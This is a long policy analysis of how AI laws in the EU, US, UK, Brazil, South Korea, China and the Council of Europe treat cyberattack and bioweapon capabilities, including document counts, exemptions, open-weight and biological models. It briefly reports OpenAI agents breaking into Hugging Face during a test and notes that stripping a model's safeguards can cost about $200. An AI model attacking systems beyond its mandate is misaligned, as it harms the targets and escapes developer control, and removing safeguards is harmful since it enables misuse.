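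The digital rights network Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) called an earlier draft of the bill "surprisingly permissive" on autonomous weapons. Even the stricter version may have a limited effect, because the Senate's text exempts systems used only for national defence, and armed forces are the most likely buyers of such weapons.

The ban on autonomous weapons covers machines such as drones that pick their own targets, so it has little to do with offensive capabilities such as helping someone break into a network or grow a pathogen. A prosecutor might try to stretch the wording to cover an AI agent that chose hospitals and attacked their computers unaided, but "autonomous weapon" normally means a machine that uses physical force. The ban would not apply to a model that wrote ransomware for a person to use.

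The Brazilian Senate's text also has duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, as the EU's does, but it defines that risk by significant effects on fundamental rights. Although mass deaths from an engineered disease would surely count, a developer reading the definition would probably think of discrimination and disinformation before pathogens, and Brazil has no equivalent of the EU's Code of Practice to correct that impression. If the bill passed, regulators could suspend a system that broke the rules, so they could act on a dangerous model if they decided to look for one.

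### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states and separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide for transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, give people a remedy when AI violates their rights, and manage risks throughout a system's life. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses they find incompatible with human rights.

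The convention's articles do not mention cyberattacks or CBRN weapons, and countries can exempt activities that protect their national security. A government could still decide that a model able to design pathogens threatens the right to life and so falls under the duty to manage risks. Another government could address only hiring software and face recognition, and both could claim to have complied. Countries also have some choice in how they deal with private companies, and the EU filed a declaration on this point when it ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

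Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty enters into force three to four months after five signatories, including at least three member states, have ratified it, according to a Council of Europe announcement. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, which counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. At the end of June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no date for the treaty to take effect for the EU.

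### Testing without a law, and a law without testing

The larger version of the exploit-finding model, which took 1.2×10^26 operations to train and can take over a typical hospital network, would face very different legal obstacles in the UK and South Korea.

If the developer cooperated, AISI could find the problem before release and warn the National Cyber Security Centre, and that warning might give hospitals a few weeks to prepare. AISI could not forbid the release. If the developer refused access, AISI would have to test the model after launch, when attackers could be testing it too.

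In South Korea, the developer would have a legal duty to manage the model's risks, and the ministry could suspend the service. But the Act does not require anyone outside the company to test the model's hacking skill before release, and developers do not have to give the model to the country's AI safety institute by then. The ministry might therefore learn what the model could do from a British report or an attack.

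China requires a form of testing before launch, but assessors mainly check content. A chatbot that refuses every politically sensitive question could reach the public without anyone having asked it to write an exploit. The authorities could fix this fairly easily by adding questions on malware and pathogens to the existing assessment, whereas the UK would first have to pass a law to make any assessment compulsory.

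British testing shows that governments have not ignored offensive capabilities, but the testing is voluntary and does not resolve Frazier's narrower complaint about the lack of targeted rules. A developer can withdraw at any time, and it has most reason to do so when it expects a bad result.

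## Do counts of AI laws show that weapons and cyberattacks are neglected?

Frazier's essay gives no count of laws, and other commentators have the opposite impression. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* criticizes policymakers for often responding immediately to risks tied to cybersecurity, misuse and national security while treating fairness and transparency with far less urgency. The most detailed count so far covers US federal documents up to January 2026. Weapons and cyberattacks come up in them more often than discrimination but less often than transparency, so the simple claim that they are neglected doesn't hold at the federal level. The count is much weaker evidence of what the law requires.

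### How the count works

Hung and colleagues took 684 federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar texts. They include enacted laws, bills, executive orders and agency documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues present the archive as a response to AI rules spreading rapidly without shared terms for describing them.

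An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document from 1 to 3 on 24 risks. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk. A score of 2 means it spends no more than a few sentences on the risk and describes no specific measures. A score of 3, which Hung and colleagues call "good coverage", means it sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

Suppose a bill specifies how banks should test their lending software for racial bias, and mentions in one sentence that AI could help people make pathogens. It would score 3 on discrimination, 2 on weapons and 1 on most of the other risks.

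The scores give two measures: breadth, the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those documents that score a 3. For weapons and cyberattacks, 112 documents mention the risk and 48 of them cover it in detail, so breadth is 16.4% and depth is 42.9%.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and flaws in their security | 332 (48.5%) | 73 | 22.0% |
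| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 (23.8%) | 72 | 44.2% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23.4%) | 62 | 38.8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 (19.0%) | 50 | 38.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 (16.4%) | 48 | 42.9% |
| Discrimination | 87 (12.7%) | 37 | 42.5% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 (12.3%) | 32 | 38.1% |

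Weapons get more attention than bias, though less than transparency and manipulation. They rank tenth of the 24 risks by mentions and joint seventh by detailed coverage, so it is hard to call them neglected.

Far more documents mention attacks on AI systems than any other topic in the table. Nearly three times as many documents mention these attacks as mention using AI to attack something else.

The table splits both bias and offensive capabilities across two rows, and the published totals do not show how many documents appear in both rows of a pair. Between 87 and 171 documents mention at least one of the two bias risks, and between 123 and 235 mention weapons or dangerous capabilities. A combined count could therefore be higher for bias, but at least 18% of the documents mention weapons or dangerous capabilities.

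### Two definitions in the wrong places

The paper's appendix contains a mistake that seems to undermine the weapons figure. The table of document counts swaps the definitions of "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" and "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", so the cyberattacks entry describes plagiarism, impersonation and humiliating sexual images.

The misplaced definitions are probably only a printing error. The appendix and the main text give the same counts for each risk name, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which uses the same list of risks, has the definition of cyberattacks and weapons in the right place. If the counts did follow the misplaced definitions, weapons would have 160 mentions and 62 detailed documents. That would put weapons almost level with transparency and further ahead of discrimination, which would further weaken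 the claim that weapons are neglected.

### Can an AI model count this reliably?

The evidence that the classifier works is limited. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that, in the pilot, researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents before choosing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the classification project, says a systematic validation study is still under way.

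The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the model tends to overstate how well a document covers a risk when the text contains general language about governance. An earlier version of the results, *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model misinterpreted the category "governance failure" so badly that readers should disregard that count. The scoring instructions that Hung and colleagues print now warn against this mistake, but 107 documents are still scored as covering governance failure in detail, more than for any other risk.

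Malware and pathogens are probably easier for a model to recognise than a failure of governance. Even so, the counts of documents that cover weapons and discrimination in detail differ by only 11, or 1.6% of the total, and a few misreadings in each direction could reverse the order. It is safer to conclude that the two get about the same amount of detailed attention. The gap between transparency and weapons is larger, at 24 documents for detailed coverage and 51 for mentions, so it would take more errors to close.

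The weapons category is also wider than offensive capability as defined here. It includes lethal autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives, and 415 of the 684 documents mention national security. Some of the 112 may therefore concern weapons the US armed forces want to build rather than ways to stop other people from building them. The published totals do not separate these two kinds of document.

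### A mention is not a duty

The archive's unit of counting favours military topics. A "document" in AGORA can be a whole law or a single section of one. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from the CSET team that maintains the archive, looked at the 147 documents that came from laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 were parts of the five annual defence authorisation acts that Congress passed in that period, an average of about 22 per act. The other 36 came from 19 other laws.

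Most of the 147 documents require very little of AI developers. They mainly commission studies, fund research, order assessments or bring people together, and very few place concrete requirements on AI systems, the Emerging Technology Observatory found. Security is the most common risk they address, but a typical provision requires the Defense Department to evaluate security products for its mobile phones. Another requires a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks. That review is useful and directly concerns offensive capabilities, but the provision doesn't prohibit a company from releasing a model that designs pathogens.

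The three-point score does not correct for this. A provision that details how an agency should carry out a study can earn the same 3 as one that forbids a release. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of depth captures how detailed the rules are, not whether they would work in practice.

The counts also give every document the same weight. One enacted text in the collection sets up a research fellowship in hydrology at the National Weather Service and lists AI among the possible topics. It counts as one document, the same as a major executive order.

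### A proposal is not a law

The wider classification project covers about 1,000 AGORA documents, including some from US states and other countries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative sorted them by legal force and found that only 43% of the "hard law" documents, those written to be legally binding, had been enacted. Another 46% were defunct, and the rest were still proposals.

Hung and colleagues do not report how many of their weapons documents are law. If the 43% held for the 48 documents that cover weapons in detail, about 21 of them would be law, and the same calculation for discrimination gives 16. These are rough guesses, because the proportion could easily differ by topic. Defence provisions are attached to a bill that Congress passes every year, so they probably become law more often than a stand-alone bill on biased hiring software.

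Bills that failed still show what legislators were considering, which is relevant because Frazier's complaint is partly about what legislatures choose to work on. But they don't show what the law requires developers to do.

The count also predates Mythos Preview, the June executive order and the FRONTIER Act, so an updated count would almost certainly include more on cyberattacks.

### What is missing from the archive

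AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI but weren't written for it, so it excludes most of the law against discrimination in hiring and lending, and the criminal law on hacking and weapons. A low count could therefore mean that lawmakers ignored a problem or that they thought an older law already dealt with it. AGORA also lacks classified documents, which are more likely to concern weapons than hiring.

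The federal count also excludes the states, which have been far more active than Congress. From January to 1 July 2026, they enacted 109 AI laws and another 28 on data centres, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

The claim that weapons and cyberattacks are neglected looks stronger for state legislatures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorted the year's state bills by subject. Automated decisions and other high-risk uses made up 11.7%, employment another 9.6% and transparency 5.9%. Bills on frontier or foundation models made up 2.9%, about a quarter of the share for automated decisions and other high-risk uses. A separate category for AI safety made up 5.4%.

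In a tally of 2025 bills, California's SB 53 counts the same as a bill to set up a task force, a category that made up 7.5% of the total. A tally can show how legislators divided their time, but not that they left the most important job undone.

### The wider map

The map of about 1,000 documents looks much like the federal count. In a snapshot from 23 March 2026, the most widely covered risks were security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered included AI welfare, interactions between AI agents, concentration of power and environmental harm. Weapons and discrimination were in neither group.

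This isn't independent confirmation, because the 684 federal documents come from the same archive and the same classifier scored them, so any mistake in one analysis is likely to be in the other. Most of the additional documents are American as well, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns against treating the results as representative of AI governance worldwide. The EU AI Act probably affects more companies than any other text in the archive, but it can easily have little effect on a count that includes hundreds of bills and defence provisions. The charge of neglect fits Japan and China better than it fits Washington, but those two countries barely affect the totals.

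### Scoring 21 prominent instruments

A different approach is to pick the most important documents and grade them more strictly. In the forum post *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, published in April, Franklin (2026) scored 21 instruments on 29 kinds of risk. The instruments include laws such as the EU AI Act, government declarations, and AI companies' safety policies. An instrument gets 0 if it ignores a risk, 1 if it only mentions it, 2 if it contains specific requirements or recommendations, and 3 if audits, penalties or other oversight back them up.

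The average over all 609 scores is 0.64, which is closer to a mention than to a rule. Franklin also grouped the risks into eight areas. "Security and conflict", the area closest to offensive capabilities, has the third-highest average, at 0.73. "Human and societal" risks average 0.35 and economic risks 0.30. By these figures, governance is weak in every area, but security is covered better than most.

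The sharpest contrast is between law and company policy. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* gives the EU AI Act 0.5 on security and conflict, compared with 2.3 for Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies and 2.0 for OpenAI's. If these scores are right, the companies' promises about weapons and hacking are far more specific than the EU AI Act's provisions.

However, Franklin also states that no company policy scores a 3 on any single risk. Scores that never exceed 2 can't average 2.3, so either that average is wrong or some company policy did receive a 3. The error is too small to close the gap between the companies and the EU, but it is a reason to doubt the exact figures.

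The EU's score of 0.5 looks too low for a separate reason. The rubric allows at most 1 for anything in a preamble, and the Act names CBRN weapons and cyberattacks only in its preamble. But the Act also contains an enforceable duty to reduce systemic risk, and a scorer who counted that duty as covering these threats could defend a much higher score.

The companies earned their high scores for detail in documents that they can rewrite. Only 2% of the scores for the eight areas are 3s, almost all of them for the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. Franklin concludes that there are plenty of statements recognising AI risks but very few mechanisms for checking compliance and punishing violations. For offensive capabilities, weak enforcement is a more accurate complaint than neglect. However, the sample is small, and Franklin chose the instruments partly for their relevance to frontier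 AI, which would tend to raise the security scores.

### How experts ranked the same risks

A risk can get a lot of attention and still get too little for how dangerous it is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks in late 2025. It was a three-round Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds.

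The experts estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. They spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An outcome was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity alongside the federal count.

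| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
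| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

Weapons and cyberattacks tie for first in severity but rank only tenth in mentions. This gives critics a better argument, that lawmakers have given these risks too little attention rather than none. The comparison can't prove this, since nobody knows how many documents should mention a risk of a given size. Hung and colleagues make a similar point about their own comparison, which uses the experts' ratings of how vulnerable different industries are. They found the largest mismatches in finance and health care. Only 93 of the 684 documents mention finance, although the experts typically rated it "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks.

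The 21% estimate covers more than deadly events such as plagues, because a series of cyberattacks that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also count as catastrophic. Its 95% confidence interval, 15.1% to 27.5%, reflects only the variation among these experts, not whether they are right. They specialize in AI risk and have no proven record as forecasters. Forecasting tournaments that used much stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

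People who study a danger may also overrate it, and the experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. To avoid this problem, a separate question had all the experts choose their three top concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks still came first, chosen by 26.8%, ahead of concentration of power at 23.5% and large-scale disinformation at 22.1%. But nearly three-quarters left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three, so there was no consensus that they should come first.

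The experts did think action would help. They put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures.

The evidence of neglect is much stronger for concentration of power than for weapons. The experts rated it almost as severe as weapons, but only one federal document in the 684 covers it in detail.

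## Which systems and users do the AI laws leave out?

The counts of AI laws don't reflect exemptions. A law can contain detailed rules on cyberattacks and still not apply to an army, to a model that never leaves its developer's computers, or to a program that designs proteins. Lawmakers chose some of these omissions, while others come from definitions written with chatbots in mind. Open-weight models are a different problem. The EU's rules cover the most capable ones, but regulators can't recall copies that people have already made.

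### Armed forces and intelligence services

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, not who is involved, so it also covers a private contractor that builds hacking software only for an intelligence service. The Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

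The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and EU lawmakers wrote in the AI Act's preamble that international law is a better framework for governing the use of lethal force. In the United States, California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

Armed forces have written some rules for themselves. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* describes an October 2024 US framework that prohibits a short list of uses, including any in the nuclear firing chain. The framework allows a longer list of "high-impact" uses with more oversight and requires risk assessments before deployment. A classified annex covers adversaries' use of AI. Rules like these can be strict, but nobody outside the government can enforce them, and a later president can withdraw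 them as easily as Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

International rules are weaker still. As of 2025, no binding standards governed how countries design, test or deploy military AI, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). Countries in UN talks on autonomous weapons have struggled to agree even on a definition. The United States proposed one that covers any system that can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further human intervention. Critics say this could include naval mines. Another influential definition covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which would exclude almost every weapon now in use.

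Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest a test based on behaviour. A system would get extra oversight if it can't work without machine learning, has the risks that machine learning brings (such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain), and helps make or inform decisions about lethal force. This would cover drones and much targeting software. It would probably not cover an AI agent that shuts down a power grid, so even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover military hacking.

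#### Models with both civilian and military uses

If the developer of the exploit-finding model sells it to both banks and a country's cyber command, the developer still has all its duties under the AI Act, because the model is not exclusively military. The cyber command's own use is exempt. A model that a contractor trained only for the cyber command is harder to classify. Article 2 exempts "AI systems", but the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, so the Commission could argue that the contractor must still assess systemic risks. However, a member state seems very unlikely to let Commission staff test its hacking tools.

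The Atlantic Council calls the boundaries of such exemptions porous and worries that civilian rules will hamper defence, for instance by raising costs or changing which tools companies offer. Civilian technology also moves into military use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, a US planning tool, and ChatBIT, a Chinese army project, among systems that developers have demonstrated. Both are based on the open-weight Llama models that Meta released for general use.

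Military tools can also end up with criminals and hostile states. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts. It used an exploit that had leaked a month earlier and is widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. An AI model that an intelligence service trained to find exploits could leak in the same way, and it could produce many exploits rather than one. Under the exemption, nobody outside the government has to check how well the service protects the model.

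### Models that stay inside the company

Most AI laws resemble product safety law, which regulates goods once they reach customers. There are good reasons to leave developers some freedom before then. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that a developer might deliberately build a dangerous model to improve its safety methods, much as some virologists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

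The EU's rules apply earlier than most, because a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a model can count as on the market even if its developer uses it only internally, as long as that use is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that writes the code for its developer's public chatbot might qualify. For models with systemic risk, any internal use can count, though it is still unclear whether testing does.

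California requires large developers to report confidentially on the risks from internal use, while neither China's chatbot measures nor any UK law covers such use.

#### What can go wrong before release

A model's weights are a file that someone can steal. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The Centre for Future Generations cites as an example Meta's original LLaMA model, which Meta offered only to approved researchers in 2023 but which soon leaked online.

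A dishonest employee who can use a model through the company's own systems doesn't need to steal it. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in cryptography and warned the government, but an employee with the same access could have sold the findings instead. A model can also do harm without anyone's help, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

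Keeping a model internal therefore doesn't make it safe, yet a law that starts at release gives companies a reason to do so. In California, a developer that releases a model capable of taking over a hospital network must publish a summary of the risks, while one that uses it in-house to write software and design the next model must send a confidential summary to an emergency agency every three months. Stricter release rules strengthen this incentive unless they also apply to internal use, as the SAFE AI Act's testing rules would. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, similarly argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

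#### Limited release, and rules before training

A developer can also share a model with a few chosen customers. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities and discussed the scheme, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*. This is safer than a general release, but it left out organizations such as clinics with old software and no security team. CEPS notes that the early access went to companies that were already large enough to get an invitation.

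The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to define which AI systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees from developers of the rest before training begins. Banning the most dangerous models would prevent their theft, since they would not exist. But nobody can test a model before training it, and the methods for guaranteeing safety afterwards are still immature. A ban would therefore have to rely on crude indicators such as the amount of computation or the type of training data. Requiring strong security and a contained test environment before training would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can check both without knowing what the model will be able to do.

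### Open-weight models

The EU AI Act exempts open models from only some of its duties. According to the European Commission, developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and the licence must allow anyone to use, change and share it without payment.

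The exemption for open models ends when a model has systemic risk, and its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model. Below that level, developers of closed models don't have to test for weapons or hacking skills either, so the exemption never excuses anyone from that testing. The exemption exists because open models help researchers and are already fairly transparent, which makes some of the paperwork redundant.

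The threshold leaves out more than the exemption does. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* estimates that training DeepSeek V3, the basis of the R1 model that drew wide attention in January 2025, took 3.28×10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the model's developer would have no duty to test whether it could help an attacker unless the Commission designated it. The paper's estimate for the largest Llama 3.1 model is 3.64×10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. But Meta released that model in 2024, so the duties for it start only in August 2027, after people have had three years to copy it.

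#### Changing a model after release

People can also change an open model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the exploit-finding model, that threshold would be 10^25 FLOP, or nearly 12 days on ten thousand chips. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation, and cost as little as $200 in research cited by the Centre for Future Generations.

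The high limit sensibly avoids treating a hospital as a frontier developer when it adapts an open model to summarise patient records. It also lets someone strip the safeguards from a model and post the result without becoming a "provider" under the Act. The original developer was supposed to consider this possibility before release, but can do little about it afterwards.

#### Why a recall doesn't work

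The AI Office can order a recall, which works for a closed model, as Anthropic showed when it switched off two models overnight in June. Open models are harder to restrict. According to CEPS, Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but the model's weights remained free to download, including from Hugging Face, despite investigations in 13 jurisdictions. Italy's complaint was about personal data, but a regulator worried about malware would have faced the same problem.

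CEPS therefore proposes legal duties for the platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. A platform could refuse to host a powerful model until its developer had published the results of hacking tests. This would work best on the day of release, before mirrors and file-sharing networks had copies. It would do nothing about weights hosted on a Chinese website, but it could still reduce the number of casual attackers, who are most likely to give up if a download is hard to find.

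#### How much time the lag provides

Defenders have some time to prepare because open-weight models are still behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the gap on cyber tasks was six to seven months, close to the top of the range that AISI found in July. If the time horizon of closed models doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a gap of six and a half months means that open models can handle tasks about two-fifths as long. This figure is rough because it combines two different measurements.

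General rankings make the gap look smaller. CEPS cites a lead of only 3.3% for the best closed model on the Arena leaderboard. But Arena ranks models by which answers users prefer, which is weak evidence of whether a model can take over a network.

A law could use the lag by requiring a developer to warn software makers as soon as a closed model gains a new hacking skill. None of the laws in force requires such a warning, though Project Glasswing did something similar voluntarily.

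### Biological AI models

Whether the EU AI Act covers biological AI models depends on what "general-purpose" means, not on any decision to exempt them. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission called compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do and raised the threshold from 10^22 after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

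*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) argues that this test misses the models that could do the most biological damage. A chatbot may help more people attempt an attack, but a model trained on proteins or DNA could help make a disease such as the 1918 influenza more transmissible or deadly. The leading biological models are well above the test's compute threshold. Brixi and colleagues put the largest version of ESM3, a protein model, at 1.07×10^24 FLOP and their own DNA model, Evo 2, at 2.25×10^24. But neither model produces human language, so a developer could reasonably conclude that the Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not apply to them.

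#### What these models can do

The AI model ESM3 takes partial information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and function, and fills in the rest. Biohub's *ESM3* reports that the model designed a new fluorescent protein that differs from its closest known relative at 96 of 229 positions. The developers estimate that evolution would take 500 million years to produce this difference. They found the protein in two rounds of 96 laboratory tests. Fluorescent proteins are useful in medical research, but the experiment shows that such a model can produce working proteins unlike any in nature.

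Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements at several steps can add up. For example, if an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each step, the chance of completing all seven is 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance to 60% at four of the steps, the total doubles to 1.6%.

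These numbers are invented. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that they treat the practical barriers, such as getting materials and avoiding detection, as a single step. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. The case for covering these models therefore depends more on what the next ones might do. EU lawmakers justified the rules for chatbots in the same way.

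#### The protein-design model and the thresholds

The imaginary protein-design model took 10^24 FLOP, about the same as the largest ESM3.

| Rule | Compute threshold | The model compared with it | Other condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI | 10^23 | 10 times over | Generates language, or images or video from text | Probably not covered |
| EU systemic risk | 10^25 | A tenth | Must first count as general-purpose | Not covered |
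| California and New York | 10^26 | A hundredth | Trained on broad data | Not covered |
| Biden's order, revoked in January 2025 | 10^23 for biological data | 10 times over | Trained mainly on biological sequences | Was covered |

The only rule that would have covered the protein-design model is the one President Trump revoked. Lowering California's threshold would not be enough to cover it, because the law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, and a developer could argue that protein sequences are narrow. To reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, the developer would have to train the model on ten thousand chips for nearly 12 days instead of 28 hours, and the model would still have to count as general-purpose.

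#### Two ways to fix the guidelines

Hopkins proposes two solutions, neither of which needs a new law. The Commission could announce that protein and DNA sequences count as "language" under paragraph 17 of the guidelines, which does not specify human language. Or it could set criteria for biological models under paragraph 20, under which a model that does not meet the usual test "exceptionally" counts as general-purpose if it is versatile enough. ESM3 stores a great deal of biological knowledge and performs many different protein tasks. Biological models also work well together. For example, one can design a viral genome and another can predict how harmful it would be.

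Redefining "language" is the weaker option. The guidelines single out language on the grounds that models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that this means human language. A broad reading would also be hard to limit. It could cover chess moves, which are strings of symbols with their own grammar, yet the guidelines give a chess model as an example of one that is not general-purpose.

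Paragraph 20 offers a better route, which Recital 98 in the Act's preamble supports. Under the recital, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data in a certain way, should count as having significant generality. The recital doesn't mention language. The guidelines count against this route, though, because their examples of narrow models include models for "physical systems", which could describe proteins.

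Either change would have a limited effect. A protein model that counted as general-purpose would have to meet the basic duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, but it would not have to undergo any biosecurity test unless the Commission also designated it as having systemic risk. The law allows this, since the designation criteria in Annex XIII include biological sequences as a type of input and output. Qureshi and colleagues prefer to combine a designation with new guidelines. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose. An amendment would be the most reliable solution, but it would take years.

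The Commission repeats the language test in its *General FAQ* but leaves itself discretion by saying that the test is "not an absolute rule" and that every model needs a case-by-case assessment. Hopkins objects that case-by-case assessment leaves models unregulated unless someone brings them to the AI Office's attention. The guidelines still had their original wording when Qureshi and colleagues analysed them in May 2026.

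#### Research models and small models

New guidelines would still miss some models, because the Act exempts those developed solely for scientific research. Hopkins thinks ESM3's largest version falls outside this exemption because it is a commercial product, but the non-profit institute behind Evo 2 could make a stronger case for being exempt. Evo 2 is also fully open, with public weights, code and training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that in biology the decision to release a model determines whether anyone can enforce safeguards later.

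The protein model that is easiest to get is also too small to meet the compute test's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Anyone can download the version of ESM3 with 1.4 billion parameters. Qureshi and colleagues give ESM3's training compute as 1.07×10^24 FLOP, but that figure is for the version with 98 billion parameters. Trained on the same amount of data, the small version would have used about a seventieth as much compute, or 1.5×10^22 FLOP.

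The developers of both open models took precautions that no law required. EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and some proteins from dangerous organisms from the training set of ESM3's downloadable version. Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, and found that the model's attempts to generate human viral proteins were effectively random. They warn that further training could undo this, which fits AISI's finding on filtered data.

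In the United States, the Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University has asked Congress for a narrow law aimed at pathogens that could cause a global catastrophe. It would set standards for testing biological models, extend oversight of risky biological research to work done on computers and in private companies, and consider restricting access to the most sensitive training data. The last measure would suit open models, because developers can't train a model on dangerous data they never had. None of the three main bills in Congress does this. Most existing US and UK rules on protein design apply only when someone tries to turn a design into physical material, according to the *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a small survey from a research hackathon.

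## Can criminal, weapons, export and liability law fill the gap?

Older laws fill part of the gap, more for biology than for cyberattacks. Breaking into a network or making a biological weapon is a crime whether or not the attacker uses AI. But most of these laws punish people or make them pay damages afterwards, and the ones that can prevent an attack have large exceptions.

### Criminal law reaches the attacker, but rarely the developer

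In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer, or to damage one on purpose by sending it malicious code. The maximum sentence is life in prison if the attacker knowingly or recklessly causes a death. Making or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or attempting to, also carries a maximum of life. Police can therefore arrest someone who is growing a pathogen as a weapon before anyone is infected.

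Accomplices are guilty too, but prosecutors generally have to show that the accomplice meant to help. One US law sets a sentence of up to 20 years for teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, if the teacher intends the weapon for a violent crime or knows that the student does. A person who coached a terrorist through cell culture could go to prison under it. A company whose chatbot gave the same advice probably would not be guilty, because nobody there knew what the user was planning.

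The US Supreme Court took a similar view of civil claims in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). It ruled unanimously that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by running publicly available services that the group used.

British law goes a little further. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used in a computer crime. If the imaginary exploit-finding model had a million customers and 1 in 10,000 were criminals, its developer would have 100 criminal customers and could hardly believe that none of them would misuse it. But under official guidance, prosecutors consider whether a tool has wide legitimate use, and this one does. The maximum sentence is also only two years.

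The intent requirement is harder to meet when no person chose the target. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and nothing public suggests that anyone at the company wanted them to. An AI agent can't be a defendant, and a developer who was merely careless has not committed the crime of hacking.

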